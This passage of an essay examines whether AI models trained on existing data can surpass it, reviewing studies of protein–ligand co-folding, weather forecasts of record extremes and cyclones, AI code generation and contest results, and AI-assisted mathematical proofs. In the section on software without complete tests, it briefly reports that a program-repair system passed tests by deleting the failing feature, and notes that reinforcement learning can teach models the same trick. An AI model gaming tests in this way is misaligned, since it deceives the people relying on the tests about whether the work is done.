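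More data of the same kind did not help much. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, but did no better on test complexes at any given level of similarity to the training data. The extra entries helped only because more of the test complexes now resembled the training data.

Other results leave open the possibility that these programs learned some physics. They usually predicted the shape of the pocket well, even for unfamiliar complexes. Even in unfamiliar pockets, they also did better with molecules that have more than a hundred close relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes share. This suggests that the training data had too few varied examples. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 could draw on billions of related sequences, while nothing comparable exists for small molecules. This difference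 is the most convincing explanation of why learning from the PDB worked so much better for proteins than for the drugs that bind to them.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* is more favourable to the programs. It tested three of them on molecules that bind to Mac1, an enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19, and concluded that they can accurately place molecules unlike those in their training data. They put the molecule's centre within 2.5 Å of the correct position in 90% to 92% of the 489 complexes, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. This test is lenient, because a molecule can be in the right place but facing the wrong way, and all the complexes involved the same enzyme. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* covered more proteins and found that the new programs generally beat older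 docking methods but struggle when a molecule binds in a way that wasn't in their training data.

The programs can get even a familiar complex wrong. Škrinjar and colleagues found a case in which all four programs built part of a molecule as its mirror image, perhaps because that made it look more like a training example. They also cite tests in which researchers mutated a pocket so that the molecule should no longer bind, and the programs placed it there anyway. Developers of newer programs, including OpenFold3 and PEARL, have started using the 2,600 complexes to check their own programs for memorisation.

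### Forecasts learned from reconstructed weather

Conventional weather forecasts come from solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The leading system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models don't solve these equations. Most learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, usually from 1979 onwards. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours later, and developers get longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back into the model. Most still rely on a physics-based system to estimate the weather at the start of the forecast.

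ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between observations, but by 2023 a network trained on it could forecast better than that sort of model. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* describes Pangu-Weather, which was trained on 39 years of data and whose forecasts matched the reconstructed weather more closely than those of ECMWF's system. The lead has grown since then. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) compared Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones with ECMWF's set of parallel forecasts. The AI model was significantly better on 99.2% of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

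This is probably because ERA5 keeps correcting its physics-based model with observations, so the network learns to predict something close to the actual weather rather than the old model's forecast. Tesauro's backgammon network surpassed the experts in much the same way, by learning from the results of games.

### Record-breaking heat

Average scores are a poor measure of performance on rare events, where the coverage of the training data should matter. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that were hotter, colder or windier than anything at the same place in the same month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, counting each grid square and time separately. They tested three leading AI models, including Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's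 GraphCast, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast.

In ordinary weather, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. In record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all of them at almost every range, and the gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The study describes this as "an implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. It suggests that the laws of physics still hold in unprecedented weather, while a network can only interpolate between patterns in its training data.

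Each AI model in the study gave a single forecast, while newer probabilistic models produce dozens of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to "likely face similar extrapolation challenges" because they learn from the same data. This ceiling argument, dated April 2026, is specific enough to test.

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, arguing that the earlier comparison was unfair because the two kinds of forecast are designed to produce different things. Developers train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 36 °C or 44 °C with equal chances. A forecast of 40 °C has an expected squared error of 16, and a forecast of 44 °C has one of 32. If the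 record is 42 °C, a model trained this way will not forecast a record, even if it has the odds exactly right. HRES is one simulated run of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 44 °C. Looking only at days when a record fell therefore gives HRES an advantage that doesn't come from better information.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They ran a second test on days when the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and HRES still did better. The second test addresses the choice of days, but not the fact that the AI models were forecasting an average.

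Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two probabilistic AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's 50 parallel forecasts for land temperatures in 2022.

| Forecast | Heat records above every parallel forecast | Improvement in predicting whether a record falls, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | |
| ECMWF with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
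| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

A simple statistical correction stopped ECMWF's forecasts from missing so many records entirely. Much of the problem was therefore that the parallel forecasts were too similar and too cool. But the AI models were still better at estimating how likely a record was.

How far to trust this result depends partly on which dataset is used to identify records. ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models clearly outperformed ECMWF's forecasts when scored against the operational estimate. Results against ERA5 were mixed, with ECMWF better at some forecast ranges. Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts at 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models were better by 7% to 19%, although half of the station records were hotter than anything the AI models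 forecast.

The April prediction failed for heat in the sense that matters to a forecaster, because the new AI models did no worse than physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues say they haven't ruled out a limit on extrapolation. They studied one variable in one year, and they defined records by the years up to 2017, so the models may have seen hotter days in later training data. Physics World reports that the April study's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

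### Storms removed from the training data

A weather record in one place may be ordinary in another, so it is hard to tell whether a model that predicts one has gone beyond its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, avoided this problem for one model by controlling its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere, which was a quarter of the data. For a third, the control, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting points and tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

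The full version and the control both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, but the version trained without strong cyclones did not. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and the pressures in this version's training data never went below 988 hectopascals in the tropics. Its forecasts barely went below 980, although a Category 5 storm is under 970. When the researchers started a forecast from an already strong storm, the model weakened it towards the range in its training data. It forecast a moderate storm for Hurricane Lee in 2023 and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still predicted ordinary weather and the paths of the storms as well as the other versions did.

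This is the best evidence for the coverage argument in either field. The objection about averages doesn't explain the result, because the control succeeded with the same design and training objective. The main reservation is that FourCastNet is an early model, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a probabilistic one.

In the same study, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms in that ocean, presumably from what it had learned in the other. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures are just as low, because they draw their energy from a different process.

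In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai an area average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm, but GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report signs that the models had drawn on storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The training data included many of these with as much rain or more. The team found no signs that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai, the sort of extrapolation that failed in the cyclone experiment. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have been the decisive test, but it was too expensive. A third AI model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

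AI weather models may have trouble with storms that take rare paths, as they do with storms of rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of typhoons from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

### When the data itself is too weak

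Training data can also cover an event but record it inaccurately, as ERA5 does with cyclones. Its grid squares are about 28 km across, too coarse to capture the strongest winds near a storm's centre, so cyclones look weaker in ERA5 than they are. A network that copies ERA5 perfectly will also underestimate their strength.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found this in current models. WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's parallel forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But both it and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's forecasts stayed closer to the reference. Both AI models had a final round of training on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but their winds were still too close to ERA5's.

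WeatherNext Cyclones, the model from Alet and colleagues, uses the same coarse grid, which many forecasters thought would prevent any model from predicting strong winds. Its developers added a second data source, a database of nearly 5,000 historical cyclones with expert estimates of each one's wind speeds. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the weather data. With it, the model predicted cyclone strength better than the US weather agency's specialised high-resolution model. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF.

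So the coarse data had contained enough information to work out how strong a storm would become. It lacked correct values of storm strength for a model to learn from, and adding a comparatively tiny number of them removed a limit that many people had attributed to the grid.

### Measuring the distance from the data

In both fields, a model's predictions can be more accurate than some measurements, and they become less reliable as cases get further from the training data. It is hard to say what counts as far. Dubai's rain was nearly twice the local maximum, but the storm was of a familiar kind. Strong winter storms in the North Atlantic have the same low pressure as hurricanes, but training on them did not help FourCastNet predict hurricanes.

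Proteins can also seem new when they closely resemble training examples. AlphaFold 3's developers treated a protein as new if its sequence was less than 40% identical to anything in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found many such proteins that had the same fold and pocket as a training example and held the molecule in the same position. Testing only on structures released after the training cutoff doesn't solve this, because about three-quarters of the molecules in newly released complexes scored above 50 for similarity to something older. Studies that count these as new cases will report that a model generalises when it may only have found a near match.

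## Computer programs: from imitating public code to passing tests

A programmer can run a program and see within seconds whether it gives the right answer, which nobody can do with a predicted protein shape. A system that writes code can therefore start by copying people and then learn from results, as AlphaGo did. The earliest systems mostly just copied, and programmers make plenty of mistakes, so many people predicted that a model trained on public code would write average code, bugs included.

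The prediction that AI coding tools would copy flaws in public code is as old as the tools. In June 2021 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, released Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. GitHub warned that the public code used for training included insecure patterns that Copilot might reproduce, according to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021). A month later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, the family of OpenAI models behind Copilot. It predicted that Codex would complete "insecure code with insecure code" even if it could write better code, and that the problem would probably get worse as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which bigger models do worse, explained that buggy passages in public code tend to come before more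 buggy passages, so a model that predicts bugs after bugs is imitating the code well.

These claims were all about a method. Chen and colleagues thought that later models might learn to write more secure code than the average developer, though they called this "far from certain". They also suggested that automated tests could provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Copying code with its mistakes

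Codex is a version of GPT-3 trained further on code from GitHub. To test their prediction, Chen and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests for each. They wrote solutions to 30 of the problems with subtle bugs that are common in real code, such as counting one step too far. They showed Codex three solved examples before each new problem. Codex solved fewer problems when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

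A good imitator should behave like this. Suppose half of all projects are careful, with a bug in 10% of their functions, and half are careless, with a bug in 50%. A model that knows nothing about a project matches the data best by putting a bug in 30% of the functions it writes. After three buggy functions, the project is almost certainly careless, and the best rate is close to 50%. After three clean functions, the best rate is about 16%. A bigger model is better at picking up such clues, which may be why the gap grew.

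*Inverse Scaling* points out that bigger models still solved more problems overall, even after buggy examples. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its ordinary output understated what it could do, much as Maia-2's weak moves understated its ability at chess.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models a harder task, finishing a half-written function that might already contain a mistake. On one benchmark, the share of functions that passed their tests fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. Sometimes the models continued as if the code were correct. In other cases they reacted to the mistake but failed to work around it, probably because good code rarely contains examples of such workarounds. The second failure looks more like a gap in the training data than faithful copying of bad code.

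To test Copilot for security flaws, Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a known weakness, and asked for up to 25 ways to finish each one. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, and so were 39% of Copilot's top suggestions. The surrounding code strongly affected the results. When a file already contained a vulnerable database query, all but one of the suggestions were vulnerable too.

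Some of the flaws came from outdated practices. Programmers once considered the MD5 method safe for storing passwords, and Copilot kept suggesting old methods like it because unmaintained code still uses them. Picking the most common answer doesn't correct this kind of mistake, just as a vote among backgammon experts in 1990 wouldn't have stopped them slotting.

So the prediction held for the early models, in that they reproduced their sources' mistakes and made more of them when the surrounding code was bad. These studies did not test whether the models' code was as good as the average programmer's. Pearce and colleagues had chosen situations that invite flaws, had no human programmers complete the same 89 files, and knew of no study of how secure GitHub's code is as a whole, so there is no human baseline to compare with their 40%.

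### Writing many programs and keeping those that work

A version of Codex with extra training on correct solutions solved 32% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Given ten attempts at each problem, it solved 60% of the problems at least once. Anyone who could test the ten attempts could therefore nearly double the score without training the model further.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, learned from 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and then from a collection of contest problems. For each new problem, it generated a huge number of programs, filtered out the bad ones, grouped the rest by similarity and submitted a small selection. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li and colleagues (2022) put it at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a contest website, and found no evidence that it copied important parts of existing solutions.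 *Programming Is Hard* (2022) reports that AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 participants, and that its estimated rating of 1,238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

Filtering by tests gets around the averaging bound even when the model rarely writes a correct program. If only one program in a thousand is correct, sampling at a low temperature is unlikely to produce one, but 10,000 varied attempts will almost certainly include at least one, which a good test will identify.

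### Rewarding programs that pass

OpenAI still relied heavily on this approach in 2024, when it entered its o1-ioi model in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and OpenAI's researchers designed the strategy for choosing which to submit by hand. The model narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

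OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that a later model, o3, passed the gold-medal score on the same problems while keeping to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It used no hand-made strategy and at most a tenth as many programs. OpenAI credits large-scale reinforcement learning, through which o3 learned to write, check and revise solutions by itself. But the company ran this test after the contest, on a version of o3 with newer training data, so live contests are better evidence.

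*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning against tests works for Nano-CC, a small Nvidia model.

1. The researchers collect contest problems, each with a set of tests that a computer can run. They used 2,847 problems at this stage.
2. In each round, the model writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems. The temperature is 1, so the attempts differ.
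3. A computer compiles the 1,024 programs and runs them on the tests. A program that earns full credit scores 1, and any other program scores 0.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each of those four is 0.75 above it and each of the other twelve is 0.25 below.
5. Training makes the tokens of the above-average programs more probable and those of the below-average programs less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

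Unlike imitation, which rewards a program for resembling what people wrote, this procedure rewards it only for working. How common a solution is in public code still matters at the start, because the model has to write a correct program at least occasionally. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore works mainly on problems near the limit of what the model can do, and researchers dispute how far it adds new abilities. Nano-CC's training also had no penalty for drifting away from its starting point, whereas AlphaStar and Diplodocus needed one.

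Before this stage, Nano-CC had learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers tested it, with one attempt per problem, on the 2025 IOI, that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of similar problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
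| Nano before this training | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |

Nearly all of the gain came from copying, though the model copied another AI rather than people. It scored slightly higher than its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro before reinforcement learning began, but stayed well below it on the other two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the IOI score only to 24.9% after 30 rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were modest partly because an attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and earn only one score at the end, which gave the model little information about which steps were good. A short run on a small model doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of large-scale training,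 but it does suggest that reinforcement learning is only part of the explanation for progress in programming, and that once a strong model exists, others can catch up with few resources by copying it.

Nano-CC gained far more from feedback during the contest. In each of five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch. This raised its IOI score from 291 to 468 points out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.

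### Contests against people

In 2025 a person could still win. In the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a Japanese competition, the heuristic division asks competitors to find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. Przemysław Dębiak of Poland beat 11 other people and an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten hours. His winning margin was about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?*

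In other contests, AI was already at or near the top. An OpenAI system ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants at that year's IOI. At the ICPC finals, where university teams of three have five hours for 12 problems, OpenAI's system solved all 12. It worked under the same time limit as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The best human team solved 11 (AiNews, *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have earned second place.

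By July 2026 the AtCoder finals were no longer close. The organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won so easily that Dębiak guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match it. In the algorithm division, which asks for exact and efficient solutions, it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved (Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026)). It scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the system had no internet access and the problems were new. It spent hours on two of them, including about three on one, which would be odd if it had been recalling known solutions.

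A larger Nvidia model, which Ficek and colleagues had adapted for the contest, then scored 535.4 on the 2026 IOI problems, above the top contestant's 498.27. The model ran under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the IOI did not supervise it.

The prediction that AI would write only average code has failed for contest problems, and so has the stronger claim that AI cannot beat the best human programmers. Sakana AI reports that its agent beat 804 people in another AtCoder contest by finding a better algorithm than the one the organisers had in mind. No one has tested whether a model could have done any of this by imitating human code alone. These systems could submit a program, see the verdict and try again, and OpenAI's system needed nine submissions for the hardest ICPC problem.

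### Software without complete tests

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, and its tests cover nearly everything that could go wrong. Even so, Ficek and colleagues found that only 3,219 of their 22,000 problems had tests reliable and fast enough for reinforcement learning. Most ordinary software is specified and tested much less thoroughly. For example, a programmer might test a login page by checking that it accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. A page that puts the user's input directly into a database query will pass both tests, but it may still let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code.

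Optimising against weak tests can also make a program worse. Chen and colleagues recall an earlier system that repaired software by generating changes and testing them. Most of its proposed repairs passed because they deleted the feature that had been failing. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do the same if no test checks for the feature.

Companies nevertheless now merge a lot of AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end about 90% were labelled as AI-written.

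The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if those changes had been markedly buggier than the developers' own. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The changes weren't trivial, since their median size nearly doubled, from 35 lines to 61. This is decent evidence that AI-written code, as the company used it, was about as acceptable as what came before. That earlier code is a higher standard than the average code on GitHub, because professionals wrote it for their own product.

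But the company's code review changed at the same time. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. With less human review, some bugs may have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes grew faster than other work, but could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced. They warn that counting reversals misses many defects and gives little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

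Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The coverage version of the ceiling argument would predict this gap if a company's old code resembles public code less than its new code does. But the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause.

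### From more code to more software

The doubling at one company looks less impressive beside the results of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers using the tools started only about 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Quartz (2026), reporting on the same study, puts the increase in releases at 20%, with 741% more lines of code. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

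Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it, and faster coding does little for those steps. As a rough illustration, suppose that writing code is a third of the work behind a release. If that third goes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 79% as long, and developers can make about 27% more releases. A gap of the size they found could therefore appear even if the code were excellent. Mediocre code, which the ceiling argument would predict, could also widen the gap by needing a lot of checking, and the release figures can't separate the two explanations.

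The two studies also measure different stages of software development. A pull request is much closer to writing code than to releasing a product, and He and colleagues say they did not measure what the extra code accomplished. The company they studied gave its developers unlimited AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so its gains were probably near the most that firms could have achieved at the time.

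How useful AI's output is may still depend on the programmer's skill. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million GitHub contributions, in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. The experienced programmers may have been catching mistakes that tests miss. At He and colleagues' company, though, engineers at all levels gained about equally, perhaps because its tools were newer or because its least experienced engineers were still professionals.

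Evidence on maintainability is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written code added to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and others in which programmers soon had to rewrite more of it. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help and found it no harder to work with.

The security evidence is older and less favourable to AI. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of earlier studies, concludes that newer versions of Copilot still produced insecure code. In one of those studies, 24.5% of the JavaScript samples that Copilot had written for real GitHub projects had security problems. Those models are several generations behind the agents of late 2026. But training against ordinary tests does little to discourage flaws that the tests don't check for, so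 better contest results are weak evidence that the flaws will disappear.

For everyday software, the prediction has failed at least once by a crude measure: one company let AI write most of its code changes and did not have to undo more of them. The prediction is still untested on security and maintenance, mainly because there is no human baseline. Pearce and colleagues published their 89 unfinished programs, so researchers could give them to a current model and a group of working programmers and compare the results.

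## Mathematics: the prediction that models would only restate known results

A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical argument, whereas software tests usually check only part of what a program should do. A system that writes proofs can therefore get reliable feedback on whether they are correct. Even so, several well-informed people argued in 2025 and early 2026 that models trained on existing writing would rearrange existing knowledge and make no major discoveries.

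### Much knowledge and few discoveries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a guest why language models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge without making a single new connection that led to a discovery. He suggested that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes him in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). Cowen had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 he was less sure.

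Patel was describing the models of the time and made no forecast, so there is nothing to score. His puzzle may have arisen because the models lacked the ability, or because they had it but nobody asked the right questions or checked the replies.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a fuller argument in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He was responding to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would make a century of scientific discoveries in five to ten years. Wolf had been a top student who could guess the exam questions in advance, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thought language models had the same weakness. They did well on tests with known answers and filled gaps between things people already knew, which he called "manifold filling". But he argued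 that major advances come from people who doubt what everyone else believes, such as Copernicus, who he said went against his entire training dataset.

Wolf limited his claim to what would happen if developers continued "on current trends", and he allowed that they might find a way to reward models for questioning what they had learned, so his claim is about how models are trained. He also expected AI to soon produce at least one formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He would not count that as a paradigm shift, just as he would not count a brilliant move in Go. In his view, the equivalent of Einstein's work in Go would be inventing the game, and in mathematics it might be linking unrelated fields to open up a new one. *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025, in *Fortune*) reports an interview three months later in which he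 took the same position.

Kevin Barreto made the prediction that is easiest to test. He and a collaborator had used AI to solve an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. In early 2026 he told Varsity, Cambridge University's student newspaper, that AI models were good at combining known ideas but could not produce the completely new concepts that the hardest problems require. He said that solving the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, would need a "fundamentally new architecture".

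### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, four months after Wolf's essay, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was consistent with Wolf's view, since the people who set olympiad problems already know the answers. The 2026 results, by contrast, settled questions that nobody had been able to answer.

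| Announced | Result | Found by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI | Mathematicians |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth outside force | OpenAI | Lean |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, unique games conjecture and hundreds of others | OpenAI | Lean, for some |
| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, and separately Anthropic | Lean |
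| 20 November | Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude | Lean |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming; the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | OpenAI | Lean, for Hirsch |

The October release alone contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, reckoned there in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

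The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicted a conjecture on which researchers had built many others. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that a certain kind of logical formula comes out true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, said that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(*cn*) steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is

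2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

where the O allows for a constant multiple. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* whatever *c* is. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 0.66 when *n* is a 31-digit number and 0.13 when *n* has about 3,000 digits. Fortnow accordingly expects no practical use for the algorithm.

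People believed conjectures of this type largely because attempts to disprove them had failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a 2024 draft that defends two similar conjectures on the grounds that many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any, and that the writer thought there were none. A model that only restated expert opinion would have agreed with the draft.

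The two results of 24 November solved what the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called her field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One was in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line relationships. OpenAI's AI found an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other result concerned the Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

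### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth has to stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup). The prize problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the flow stays smooth. Proving version C or D would show that a blowup can happen in a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it.

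Most experts left the force out, because they assumed that it made no difference to whether a blowup could happen. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, realised that it might offer a way to break the equations, as Scientific American explains. The mathematician Terence Tao sets out their strategy for a general equation. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes it as

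*N*(*u*) = *f*

where *u* is the motion of the fluid, *f* is the outside force and *N* stands for the laws of motion. Start with a smooth motion *u* and add a much finer ripple *v*. The new motion needs a slightly different force:

*N*(*u* + *v*) = *f* + *g*

The aim is to choose a ripple that nearly obeys the equation without added force, so that *v* is large while the extra force *g* is tiny. According to Tao (2026), this is possible because the existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Just before the blowup, the ripple dominates the flow, and a still finer ripple starts to grow on top of it. Infinitely many such rounds in a finite time produce the blowup.

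The difficulty is that the extra forces must add up to a smooth force. A force is smooth if its rate of change stays finite, as does the rate of change of that rate, and so on without end. Suppose each ripple is twice as fine as the one before. Taking a rate of change then multiplies the *j*th force by roughly 2ʲ. If the forces shrink by a factor of four each round, they quickly become negligible, but their third rate of change doubles every round. The forces therefore have to shrink faster than any power of the fineness grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved a blowup, but their combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize.

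OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The force starts the fluid from rest, and the fluid's own motion then produces the blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search, which began on 1 September with an internal model that was still in training. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to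 Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

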